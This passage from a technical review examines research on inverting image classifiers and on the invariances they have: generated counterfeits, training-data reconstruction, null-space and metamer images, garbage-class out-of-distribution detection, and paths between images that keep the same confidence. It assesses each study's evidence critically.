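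The orthogonality term uses the same features. G_ij is the dot product of the features of images i and j, and I_ij is 1 when i and j are the same image and 0 otherwise. If the features have length one, the three images score 2 × (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49) / 9, or 0.43. Because the term squares the similarities, it penalizes the most similar pairs most heavily, whereas the cosine term gives every pair the same weight.

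As written, both terms are computed over the whole batch, regardless of class. Suppose a generator produced one fixed image for each of ten classes, and the features of different classes were orthogonal. In a batch of 100 images, ten per class, the cosine term would be only 0.09, even though every class had collapsed to a single image. A low cosine score is therefore weak evidence of variety within a class, and averaging only over pairs with the same label would be a better measure.

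### What the experiments measured

The first version of the paper, from July 2024, covered only MNIST. Suhail and Sethi reported that the classifier was over 99 per cent accurate and that it gave more than 90 per cent of the generated images the intended label, a share they call inversion accuracy. The longer paper added FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing in MNIST's format), SVHN and CIFAR-10, and reported an inversion accuracy of over 95 per cent without breaking the figure down by dataset.

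The other results are pictures, including a grid of generated images for each dataset, with one row per class, and two-dimensional maps of the images' features. The researchers judged by eye that the images were diverse and unlike the training data. They also recommend random vectors over learned label codes and a high weight on the cosine term, but they did not measure how much either choice contributes.

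The grids are weaker evidence of variety than they appear, because each column comes from a different generator. The images in a row could differ even if every generator had fully collapsed and produced only one image per class. The feature maps are more informative. In one, the images for each class formed two clusters, and a higher weight on the cosine term produced more clusters. But if the number of clusters depends on a weight the researchers chose, it doesn't measure how many distinct kinds of image the classifier accepts.

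Suhail and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a few active units, to look for recurring patterns in the classifier's features. Training images and generated images of the same class activated different units. The classifier therefore seems to reach the same label through partly different features, and the researchers suggest using this difference to detect unusual inputs.

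### Variety in the classifier's own features

A diversity term based on the classifier's features can't reward changes that the classifier ignores. In the three-pixel classifier, the images (0.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.8) have the same hidden values, so their cosine is 1 and the loss treats them as copies. Likewise, if the last layers of a real network discard the background, the generated images could all have the same background without increasing the loss. Images that look alike to people can also have very different features, since small changes to an image can greatly alter a network's activations. Also measuring variety in the pixels or in another network's features would guard against both problems.

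Inversion accuracy doesn't measure coverage either, because a generator with one good image per class could score 100 per cent. *Sample weighting as an explanation for mode collapse in generative adversarial networks* (2020) similarly notes that using a classifier to count the generated images in each class doesn't reveal a collapse within a class.

An example in *Generator Born from Classifier* (2023) shows that a generator can produce samples that the classifier labels as intended while omitting much of each decision region. The researchers placed 18 points on a circle, divided them into three classes and trained a small network on them. The network's decision regions extended well beyond the points, but a generator trained against such a network produced samples close to them, as intended, because the aim was to recover the training data. In two dimensions, the omission is visible on a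 plot. For images, one could take inputs that another method had found in the region, such as evolved patterns, and check whether the generator can produce anything close to them. Suhail and Sethi made no such comparison, and both 2024 papers leave quantifying aspects of the technique to future work.

### Counterfeits and training-like images

*Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (Suhail and Sethi, March 2025) replaces the random vector with a one-hot vector, which has 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. The KL term then reduces to −log q_y, which is the cross-entropy term, so both now favour complete certainty. Suhail and Sethi describe the classifier as "near perfectly confident" in the resulting images, which they call counterfeits because the images differ from the training data. The paper reports confidence values only beside the example images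 and gives no average or count of failures. Evolved fooling images had already reached such confidence on MNIST, so the paper's contribution is a generator that can produce such images in bulk.

A different set of changes makes the images resemble real ones. In *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction*, Suhail and Sethi (2024) expect a classifier to be more confident on its training images than on random generated ones, and its output to change less when a training image changes slightly. They also expect the loss on training images to have a smaller gradient with respect to the classifier's weights, because training has already reduced the loss there. They therefore use one-hot vectors, also apply the KL and cross-entropy terms to slightly altered copies of each image, and penalise large gradients. Two further terms keep pixel values between 0 and 1 and penalise large differences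 between neighbouring pixels.

The images mostly stop looking like digits, clothes and small objects when these loss terms are removed. The classifiers in both cases had the same kind of architecture and were trained on data from the same sources, so the difference in appearance comes largely from the loss. The smoothness term in particular reflects knowledge about photographs rather than about the classifier.

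Image quality fell as the number of training examples rose from 1,000 to 60,000 for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and from 1,000 to 10,000 for the other two datasets. This would be expected if the generator recovers images that the classifier has memorised, since memorising is easier with fewer examples. But the evidence was again only pictures, and for SVHN the researchers used a cleaned set with one digit per image.

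Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Privacy Preserving Properties of Vision Classifiers*, later compared each generated image with the closest training image using structural similarity, a score based on brightness, contrast and structure that is 1 for identical images. The averages ranged from 0.58 for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 0.83 for a fully connected network on MNIST. Fully connected networks scored highest on all four datasets. The researchers attribute this to these networks' separate weights for every pixel, which could make it easier to memorise images. They also report that convolutional networks scored lowest on every dataset, but on SVHN the transformer scored slightly lower, at 0.68 against 0.69.

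These scores don't establish that any training image leaked, because any well-formed 7 will be fairly similar to the closest of thousands of training 7s, whether or not the classifier memorised one. The missing baseline is how similar held-out test images are to their closest training images. If the reconstructions scored no higher, they would show only that the generator had learned what the class looks like. Suhail, Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *TLDR*, also evaluate reconstructions with structural similarity and conclude that sharing a trained classifier raises serious privacy concerns.

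### Retraining with a garbage class

Generated images can also go back into the training data, as the evolved fooling images did in Nguyen and colleagues' work. *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Suhail, Shaik and Sethi (2025), builds a similar step into training from the beginning. They give the classifier an extra "garbage" class, which at first contains only random noise. After each pass through the training data, they generate images for every class and add them to the garbage class, and the classifier then trains on the enlarged set. The generated images are incoherent at first but begin to resemble the training data after several rounds.

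This suggests that retraining removes many incoherent images from the decision regions of the real classes, or at least makes them harder for this generator to find.

In December 2025, Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025), in *TIE*, added a filter that moves an image into the garbage class only if the classifier is unsure about it. For K classes, including garbage, their uncertainty score works out as

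U = 1 − (K Σ p_i² − 1) / (K − 1),

where p_i is the probability of class i. The score is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes are equal. With eleven classes, a confidence of 90 per cent, with the rest spread evenly, gives a score of 0.21, and 99.9 per cent gives 0.002. The cut-off is the average score of the training images plus half a standard deviation. If the training images averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the cut-off would be 0.1, so the first image would go into the garbage class and the second would not. The filter therefore spares confident counterfeits, which are the more serious errors.

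The paper also gives the cosine term as one minus the similarity. Minimising that would make the images more alike, although the term is meant to promote diversity. The formula may be a misprint, but if the code matches it, this term would help explain why the images turn into typical examples of their class, because its weight rises from 10 to as much as 100 during training.

To test detection, the researchers trained on one dataset and measured what fraction of the images from each of the other three the classifier put in the garbage class. The table shows the average of those three fractions. In the "noise only" column, the garbage class received no generated images.

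| Trained on | Noise only | May 2025 loop | TIE | TIE's accuracy on its own test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30.4% | 84.0% | 96.0% | 99.1% |
| FashionMNIST | 37.6% | 85.6% | 92.4% | 92.6% |
| SVHN | 34.0% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.3% | 82.3% | 93.9% | 85.5% |

Generated images clearly helped more than noise alone, without lowering accuracy on the real classes. TIE also covers CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Detection stayed above 80 per cent for every pair of datasets, though the TinyImageNet classifier labelled only 54.8 per cent of its test images correctly. The gains may not carry over to full-sized photographs, because none of these experiments uses them and Nguyen and colleagues' retraining had very different effects on MNIST and ImageNet.

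It is unclear whether the filter accounts for TIE's improvement over the May figures. *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop without the filter but reports the same sixteen results for these four datasets as TIE. The comparison with noise also does not show whether the images have to come from inverting the classifier. The same number of other varied synthetic images might work as well.

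Some images from other datasets receive an ordinary label instead of the garbage class. In May 2025, the researchers reported that the classifier was less confident about every one of these images than about any real test image, so a clear threshold could separate them. According to the student abstract, this holds only "on average". TIE's figures also don't fit a clear threshold. When the cut-off on the uncertainty score accepted 95 per cent of real images, it also accepted 96 per cent of the MNIST images that the SVHN classifier had given an ordinary label. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, it accepted between 61 and 82 per cent of such images, depending on their source.

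These percentages apply only to the images that escaped. About 16 per cent of CIFAR-100 images escaped the CIFAR-10 classifier's garbage class and 66 per cent of those passed the threshold, so about 11 per cent of all CIFAR-100 images got through both stages. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, worked far better for the MNIST classifier, accepting less than 1 per cent of the escaped images from any other dataset. But with the CIFAR-10 classifier, it accepted 94 per cent of the escaped CIFAR-100 images. For future work, Suhail and colleagues suggest giving each real class its own garbage class, which they expect would reduce the need for thresholds.

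All of these tests use images from other datasets. A harder test would repeat the search after retraining, as Nguyen and colleagues did. For TIE, that would mean freezing the finished classifier and training a new generator against it with one-hot vectors, to see whether that generator can still produce counterfeits.

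## Changing an image while the classifier's output is held exactly fixed

Suhail and Sethi's generators only had to produce images that received the right label, so the images could differ in confidence and in every logit. For some networks, one can use linear algebra to compute large changes to an image that leave all its logits exactly the same.

### Free directions in a linear layer

The simplest digit classifier has a single layer, which multiplies the 784 pixel values of an MNIST image by a table of weights W, with one row for each digit, and adds a constant to each of the ten results to get the logits. Adding a change v to the image leaves all ten logits the same if Wv = 0. Each of these ten equations removes at most one of the 784 degrees of freedom, so at least 774 independent directions remain. These directions span the null space of W, and adding any combination of them to any image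 preserves the logits, no matter how large the change is.

A deeper network inherits the null space of its first layer, because a change that doesn't alter the first layer's output can't affect later layers. Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, define the null space of a whole network f as all directions v for which f(x + av) = f(x), for every image x and every number a. The first layer of their MNIST network maps 784 pixels to 32 units, which leaves 752 independent directions in which an image can change without changing the output.

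Any image can be split into a part inside the null space, which doesn't affect the network's output, and a remainder at right angles to it, which determines the output. Li and Short combined the null-space part of one image with the remainder of another. In one example, they added the null-space part of a 7, scaled to 51 per cent, to the remainder of a 2, scaled to 20 per cent. The result looks like a noisy 7, but the network classified it as a 2 with 99.9 per cent confidence.

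The network gives this picture exactly the same output as the 2 faded to 20 per cent, which is why the researchers had also trained it on faded digits. In a clothing example, a shirt hidden under a picture of trousers got a confidence of 86.4 per cent, the same as the faded shirt alone, which confirms that the ignored part contributes nothing.

Li and Short point out that retraining on such images can't remove the null space, because it follows from the architecture. With 32 units, an image can change in at least 752 directions without affecting the output, whatever the weights are. But training determines which directions, so it could change how much of a digit's visible shape lies in them.

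### ReLU units and pixel limits

A convolutional network may have no null space in this sense. One 3 by 3 filter, applied without padding the image's edges, turns 784 pixels into 676 numbers, which leaves 108 independent directions in which the image can change without changing those numbers. Six filters produce 4,056 numbers, and usually no change to the image keeps all of them fixed. Such a network discards information at later steps, and what it discards depends on the image.

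ReLU is one of these steps. A positive output equals the sum that reached the unit, but an output of zero is consistent with any sum that is zero or negative, as *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2022) explains. The preimage of a layer's activations is therefore defined by one equation for each active unit and one inequality for each inactive unit. In the three-pixel case, a unit that computes max(0, b − a) returns zero for every image in which a is at least as bright as b.

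*Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) works out when these conditions leave a single image, a bounded set or an unbounded one. The researchers trained an MNIST network with 3,500 units in its first layer. If a test digit activates 784 or more of them, the equations normally determine every pixel. Digits that activated fewer than about 723 all had unbounded preimages. Between those counts, some preimages were bounded but allowed only changes too small to see. In a smaller network with 100 first-layer units, the researchers turned a 3 into a 6, and into a 4, without changing any activation.

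Replacing ReLU with an invertible function only partly removes the problem. Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative sums by a small number, such as 0.01, instead of setting them to zero. Two negative sums that differ by 1 then give outputs that differ by 0.01. The unit is no longer exactly invariant to changes in negative sums, but it is still very insensitive to them, and inverting it magnifies any error in a negative output a hundredfold.

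Pixel limits also restrict the free directions. Most of an MNIST image is black, and moving in a random null-space direction will almost certainly push some of those pixels below zero, the value for black. Resetting them to zero upsets the cancellation that kept the output fixed. In the three-pixel classifier, lowering a by 0.25 and b by 0.5 preserves the logit, but from (0.5, 0, 0) this would make b negative. Resetting b to zero would then lower the logit from 1 to 0.5. Li and Short fade both images first to leave room for their changes.

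### Working from a prescribed output

The backward method of Pattichis and colleagues undoes a layer of weights by subtracting the layer's constants from the wanted values and multiplying the result by the pseudoinverse of the weights. This gives the smallest input that produces those values. The method then adds the random null-space vector, scaled to the same length as that input. Some directions barely affect a layer's output, and inverting them means dividing by a number close to zero. The method is inexact because it drops these directions when the layer's strongest response is more than, say, 100 times its response to them.

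Their forward method, the root-finding search from random images, computes the Jacobian J, a table of how fast each output changes with each pixel. An algorithm called Levenberg–Marquardt then takes up to 30 steps towards the wanted output. In its basic form, each step is

Δ = −Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹r,

where r is the gap between the current and wanted outputs and λ limits the size of the step.

With ten outputs, J has ten rows, and every step is a linear combination of those rows. Thirty steps can therefore change the image in at most 300 of 784 independent directions, and the random starting image stays unchanged in the other 484 or more. The results would contain a lot of noise regardless of what the classifier had learned.

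| Network | Method | Accuracy on validation digits |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | Backward | 91.5% |
| Two linear layers | Backward | 95.4% |
| Six linear layers | Backward | 96.9% |
| ViT-tiny (transformer) | Forward | 95.7% |
| DINOv3-Base (transformer) | Forward | 99.8% |

Even the transformer that misclassified only 0.2 per cent of real digits gave the generated images a score of at least 0.9 for the target digit, but the researchers do not report how many attempts failed. Neither procedure includes a step to keep pixel values within the permitted range, so some of these images may contain values that no real image could have.

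### Keeping the logits and swapping the rest

A preimage contains meaningless pictures, such as static. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for recognisable pictures of other classes in it. They built an invertible network, in which every layer can be undone exactly, so the final layer contains as many numbers as the image. The classifier uses some of these numbers as logits, ten for MNIST and 1,000 for ImageNet, and doesn't use the rest. The design lost little accuracy. Its top label was wrong for 29.5 per cent of ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 30.4 per cent for ResNet-18, a common convolutional network.

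Jacobsen and colleagues made new images by combining the logits from one picture with all the network's other outputs from a second, then running the network backwards. The result looks like the second picture, sometimes with coloured blotches, but the classifier gives it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The researchers call such images metamers and conclude that one can attach any content to any set of logits. Their evidence is a selection of examples rather than a test with human judges.

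They also tried an ordinary ResNet-152, which can't be run backwards. They took 3,000 gradient steps from one picture to bring its logits close to those of another, and again got pictures whose content didn't match their logits.

Suppose an image looks like a dog but has the same logits as a photograph of a cat. The classifier is too insensitive to the difference between the image and the cat photograph, since the content is completely different but the logits are the same. It also gives the image very different logits from an ordinary photograph of the same dog, which makes it too sensitive to a change that people consider irrelevant. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that one image can fit both descriptions. In the ResNet test, the search began at a real photograph, so the change may have been small and the result may be an ordinary adversarial example, an image altered slightly to make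 a classifier get it wrong.

An artificial task avoids this ambiguity because its classes are exactly defined. The inputs are points in 100 dimensions that lie on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10. A classifier can ignore the last coordinate and still classify random points perfectly, since the other 99 contain nearly all the length. Take a point on the inner sphere whose last coordinate is 0.1. Raising that coordinate to 9.95 moves the point to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's output. Jacobsen and colleagues trained an invertible network on half a million points from the two spheres, and it classified every held-out point correctly. Swapping the numbers that the network didn't use for its prediction still moved points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

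### Why cross-entropy permits the swap

The explanation that Jacobsen and colleagues give uses mutual information. I(y; z) measures how much knowing z reduces our uncertainty about the label y. An invertible network loses nothing about the image x, so

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s),

where s stands for the logits and n for the unused numbers. The last term is whatever n adds about the label once we know s.

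With ten equally common digits, the label carries 3.32 bits of information. Training with cross-entropy pushes I(y; s) towards this value, and the last term is zero when I(y; s) reaches it. But n can still contain a second copy of the same 3.32 bits. If the loop at the top of a 9 is enough to identify it in the training data, minimising the loss doesn't require the logits to depend on the tail as well. Replacing n then replaces the tail, and possibly most of what people recognise as the digit.

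The researchers confirmed that this second copy exists by training a separate classifier on the unused numbers alone, without synthesising any images. It misclassified 0.34 per cent of ordinary test digits, slightly fewer than the 0.39 per cent misclassified using the logits.

Their remedy, independence cross-entropy, is to train the network against such a classifier. For one image, the loss is

L = −log p(y | s) + log q(y | n),

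where p is the confidence in the correct label based on the logits, and q is a second classifier's confidence in it based on n. The second classifier tries to raise L by predicting the label well, while the main network tries to lower it by leaving nothing in n to predict from. A further term pushes the unused numbers towards independent normal distributions. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that if n contains no information about the label, the logits keep all of it even when the data change, as long as the change doesn't make n informative, either alone or in combination with the logits.

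With the new loss, the error on test digits was 0.38 per cent, and the error of a classifier trained on the unused numbers rose from 0.34 to 27.7 per cent. Guessing would give an error of about 90 per cent, so the unused numbers still contain a good deal of label information and the theorem's condition doesn't hold, although the researchers describe the problem as fixed. Swapping the unused numbers now changed a digit's style but left it recognisable as the original digit. The swap was the same as before, so this improvement comes from the networks and not from the way the pictures were made.

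Jacobsen and colleagues also tested the loss on shortcut cues, features that predict the label in the training data but don't define the class. In one dataset, the position of a single added pixel revealed the digit during training, and the test images had no such pixel. The invertible network's error on those images was 57.1 per cent with ordinary cross-entropy and 34.7 per cent with the new loss. In another dataset, each digit had its own background texture during training, and the test images had random textures. The new loss reduced the error from 73.7 to 60.0 per cent. The paper's headline improvement of up to 38 points is relative to an ordinary ResNet. With the same architecture, the gains are 22 and 14 points.

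### Reconstructing photographs from their logits

Even if any content can go with any logits, the logits can still reveal a lot about a picture beyond its class, as Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*. They trained a generator on ImageNet photographs, each paired with its 1,000 logits from a frozen classifier. The generator takes the logits and 120 random numbers and produces an image of 64 by 64 pixels. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones and to check whether an image fits its logits, and the generator learns to produce images that pass both tests.

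For photographs that neither network had trained on, the reconstructions generally had the right colours, textures and background. They often had the wrong number of objects or put them in slightly wrong positions, and could be mirror images of the original. Even photographs that the classifier mislabelled were reconstructed well. Teterwak and colleagues infer that the classifier represented these photographs adequately but had the boundary between classes in the wrong place.

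The clearest reconstructions came from a robust ResNet-152, trained so that small adversarial changes to an image don't change its prediction. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 photographs, and 76.5 per cent of the time they judged the robust network's version closer to the original than the standard network's. The robust network's reconstructions were also closer by an automatic measure of visual similarity, and they changed less than the standard network's when the random numbers were changed but the logits were kept the same. This suggests that the robust network's logits determine more of the picture, although a standard network's logits might contain similar detail in a form that this generator couldn't learn to decode.

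Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax output, but in the robust network it changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. Some of the visible difference between images with the same confidence may therefore come from differences in this constant.

However, many of the reconstructions don't produce the same logits as the original image. When Teterwak and colleagues ran reconstructions of correctly classified photographs back through the classifier, the label matched the original only 54 per cent of the time for the robust network and 49.3 per cent for the standard one. Matching all 1,000 logits is much stricter than matching the label, so the reconstructions are better described as plausible photographs for a set of logits than as inputs that produce exactly those logits.

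### Why the two findings are compatible

In the three-pixel classifier, whose logit is 2a − b, the logit can reveal the value of c even though the classifier ignores that pixel. Suppose the three pixels are equally bright in every real image. The logit is then 2a − a = a, so a reconstructor that has learned this regularity can turn a logit of 0.6 into (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and get all three pixels right. But the image (0.8, 1, 0) also has a logit of 0.6. Exact inversion can find this image, while the reconstructor never would, because it looks nothing like the training images.

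The same reasoning applies to photographs. Teterwak and colleagues' generator reconstructs a photograph that is likely, among images like those in ImageNet, to have produced a given set of logits. Jacobsen and colleagues found other images with the same logits, regardless of how probable those images were given that output. A correct background in a reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that the classifier responds to backgrounds, since the generator may have inferred the background from the type of object.

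Unusual photographs show the influence of that input distribution. When the generator was given the logits of photographs rotated by 90 degrees, it produced badly distorted animals but still reconstructed textures such as undergrowth fairly well. Animals in ImageNet are nearly always upright, while such textures have no usual orientation. Teterwak and colleagues note that either the classifier or the generator could be responsible for the distortion.

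The networks also differed. Jacobsen and colleagues attacked networks with ordinary training, and their MNIST network had only ten logits to represent an image. Earlier work has found it hard to make two images of different classes produce nearly the same logits in a robust network, and much easier in a standard one. Besides making reconstructions clearer, robust training may therefore reduce the number of recognisable images that share the same logits.

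### Less sensitivity can bring more invariance

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) argues that robust training can make a classifier ignore changes that matter. This training teaches the classifier to keep its label for every change up to a chosen size, measured in pixels. But the number of pixels changed is a poor measure of whether an image's meaning has changed. Changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, whereas moving the 3 slightly to one side changes more pixels and leaves it a 3. With a limit below 20 pixels, the classifier may still misread the shifted 3, while a limit high enough to cover the shift also requires it to label the 5 as a 3, so no limit prevents both errors.

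To test this, Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 MNIST test digits without using any classifier. For each digit, they found a similar training image of another class, aligned the two with small rotations, shifts and resizing, and made the digit more like that image, within a limit. One version changed a few pixels freely, 26 on average in the successful cases. The others changed every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the people who saw it agreed on a new label.

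The table shows how often three classifiers agreed with people on the successful alterations. All three were right on 99 per cent of unaltered digits. Binary-ABS is another classifier designed to be robust.

| Alteration | Successes out of 100 | Ordinary network | Trained to resist changes of 0.3 | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels | 55 | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| Every pixel, up to 0.3 | 21 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
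| Every pixel, up to 0.4 | 37 | 51% | 16% | 8% |

Some of these percentages are based on few images, but they all support the same conclusion. In another series of networks, those trained to resist larger changes agreed with people less often.

Another classifier came with a proof that it would correctly label at least 87 per cent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits altered within that limit, it gave the original label 96 times but agreed with people only 63 per cent of the time. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and on these it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time. The proof is valid, but the original label counts as correct in it even when the picture has become a different digit.

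Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST contains few digits that lie this close to another class. MNIST also has crude features that stay the same when an image changes a lot. For example, the number of pixels brighter than mid-grey is fairly good at predicting whether an MNIST digit is an 8, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

This is consistent with the clearer reconstructions from robust networks, because Tramèr and colleagues studied labels and small changes, whereas the reconstructions depend on logits. A robust network can give a 3 and the altered 5 the same label but different logits.

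Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks on digits that they rotated and shifted before changing the pixels. Those networks agreed with people more often, but the ones trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse than a network with no defence.

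## Paths between unrelated images that keep one prediction

Jacobsen and colleagues gave one picture the logits of another, but they didn't look at the images in between. A decision region might consist of many disconnected pieces, or it might be a single piece in which a photograph of a goose can change gradually into a picture of a dog while the label stays "goose". If the images that don't match the label were in separate pieces, it might be possible to relabel them without affecting the part that contains real photographs.

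### Level Set Traversal

In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) trace such gradual changes with an algorithm called Level Set Traversal, which moves from a source image towards a target image of another class. At each step, it removes the part of the move that would change the classifier's confidence in the source class. Unlike exact null-space changes, which keep every logit the same, this method tracks only this confidence and lets it vary a little, but it works on any network whose gradients are available.

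Let x be the current image, t the target, and g the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the source class. The update is

x_new = x + η(Δ − cg) + u, where Δ = t − x and c = (g · Δ) / ‖g‖².

The vector cg is the part of the move that lies along the gradient. The remainder is at right angles to the gradient, so a short step in that direction hardly changes the loss. The step size η is 0.01, so each step covers 1 per cent of the remainder. The last term, u, is a small push that raises the confidence and changes no pixel value by more than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search ends after 400 steps, or earlier if the confidence drops more than 0.2 below that of the source image.

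In a two-pixel example, the image has pixels a and b, and the classifier's logit is 2a − b² for the source class and 0 for the other. The source image (0.5, 0.5) has a logit of 0.75, and the target (0, 1) has a logit of −1. The full move from source to target is (−0.5, 0.5). At the source, the gradient of the loss points along (−2, 1), and subtracting the part of the move in that direction, (−0.6, 0.3), leaves (0.1, 0.2). Taking this as one step gives (0.6, 0.7), where the logit is 0.71, slightly too low because the line of equal confidence is curved. Taking a tenth of the step gives (0.51, 0.52), where the logit is 0.7496. Making the step ten times shorter makes the error a hundred times smaller, so the push u can easily correct it.

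In two dimensions, the images with a logit of 0.75 form a single curve. The path along it stops at about (0.58, 0.63), far from the target. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so 150,527 independent directions remain after removing one. How close the path can get to the target still depends on how close the source class's decision region comes to the target.

### Confidence along the paths

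Balasubramanian and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, DeiT-S, each in an ordinary version and a robust version trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. They used about 1,000 ImageNet source images with five targets each. After running the algorithm, they measured confidence in the source class along the straight line from each source to the endpoint of its path, and over the triangles formed by a source and two endpoints. LPIPS measures perceptual distance using AlexNet's activations, and is 0 for identical images.

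| Network | Confidence in the source image | Average on straight lines | Average over triangles | LPIPS from endpoint to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.057 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.024 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.219 |

In one example, the ordinary ResNet-50 is very confident in "goose" for every image on a path that ends at what looks like a Scottish terrier. Endpoints for the robust DeiT-S contain visible traces of the source image but still look much more like the target. In two rows of the table, the average confidence along the lines is higher than the confidence on the source image. The paths therefore stay at or above a certain confidence but don't keep to one exact level.

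For the ordinary ResNet-50, the largest difference in any colour value between the endpoint and the target image averages 0.046, or about 12 of 255 levels. Such an endpoint is in effect an adversarial example, and this way of reaching one was new in 2023, though adversarial examples were already known. Balasubramanian and colleagues also took 1,000 pairs of images in which a standard attack had altered one to receive the other's label. Median confidence in that label fell almost to zero along the straight line between the two. The network can therefore classify two slightly altered terrier images as geese, but stay confident in that label along the straight line to a real goose image from only one of them.

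The distance to the target depends heavily on settings such as the number of steps and the size of the push. If each step closed 1 per cent of the gap, 1.8 per cent of it would remain after 400 steps. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the typical (root-mean-square) pixel difference fell from 0.141 after 100 steps to 0.008 after 400, close to the 0.007 expected if each step closed 1 per cent of the gap. Most of the remaining difference is therefore distance that the algorithm had yet to cover. Without the push, the endpoints had an LPIPS distance of 0.147, but a push a tenth of the usual size reduced this to 0.002. The path gets so close to the target because the network is very sensitive to small changes in the right direction, which also makes adversarial examples possible.

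Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks more invariant over large regions, which would agree with what Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST. The ResNet-50 results support this, since the robust version was more confident over the triangles than the ordinary one, even though it was less confident in the source images. However, the robust DeiT-S was less confident over the triangles than the ordinary DeiT-S, and its confidence there was no higher relative to its confidence in the source images.

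Part of the ResNet difference also comes from where the paths end, since a triangle is easier to cover when its corners are further from the targets. When the researchers stopped the ordinary ResNet-50's paths after 200 steps, the endpoints were at an LPIPS distance of 0.064 from the targets, similar to the robust network's. The average over the triangles rose from 0.56 to 0.70, closing about half of the gap to the robust network's 0.83. The CIFAR-10 results need the same caution. Three robust networks stayed within 0.1 of the source confidence over more than 99 per cent of the triangles, compared with 81 per cent for an ordinary network, but their endpoints were much further from the targets.

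### Whether the high-confidence sets are star-shaped

A set is star-shaped if it has a central point from which the straight line to every member stays inside the set. This is a weaker condition than convexity, which requires the straight line between any two members to stay inside. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a "star-like substructure" in the high-confidence sets, with the source image at the centre and paths extending towards perhaps every image of every other class.

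The word "substructure" is important, because any collection of line segments that share one end is star-shaped by definition. The finding is that unbroken lines exist from an ordinary photograph towards arbitrary images of other classes. The whole set is star-shaped around that photograph only if unbroken lines run from it to every member, including those that the algorithm doesn't produce. The standard attacks produced images with high confidence in a class, but the line to them from a real member of the class usually passed through images with almost no confidence in that class. A real image with such a broken line can't be the centre of a star that covers the whole set, although some other point might be.

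In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) similarly infer that the "ship" region of a network that distinguishes ships from planes is star-shaped. They found that 89 per cent of the straight lines between correctly classified test images of ships stayed in the region, and that chains of such lines connected every pair of images. But a chain can bend around points outside the region, so their result shows only that these images all lie in one connected piece.

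An earlier paper, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), found connected regions that are not convex. The researchers first tried the straight line between two inputs with the same label. If the line left the region, they moved its midpoint to a nearby point with the right label and repeated the procedure on each half. They tested CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, on 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two real photographs, a photograph and an image of another class altered until it received the photograph's label, and a photograph and random noise altered in the same way. The procedure found a path every time. About 80 per cent of random mixtures of two photographs with the same label kept that label, but mixtures of five or more usually lost it.

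Fawzi and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest why the prediction often stays the same along a straight line between two photographs. For a version of LeNet, they identified the 200 directions, out of 3,072, in which the decision boundary curves most and to which the network is most sensitive. The difference between two photographs had only 10 per cent of its length in those directions, compared with 25 per cent for random noise and 64 per cent for adversarial changes. Moving from one photograph towards another therefore mostly involves changes that have little effect on this network's prediction. This would also make Level Set Traversal easier, since it has to remove only a small part of the move.

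### Joining inputs with similar predictions

Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, studied connections between all kinds of inputs on which a network has very low loss. They call these inputs modes, a term from research on networks' weights, where paths of low loss often join separately trained solutions.

To join two images, A and C, the method computes the loss along the straight line between them and finds the point B where it is highest. It then adjusts B by gradient descent, allowing only changes at right angles to the line, until the loss at B is low. The new path runs straight from A to the adjusted image and then straight to C. If the loss is still too high anywhere on either half, the method repeats the procedure on that half. The limit was a loss of 0.001, which corresponds to 99.9 per cent confidence.

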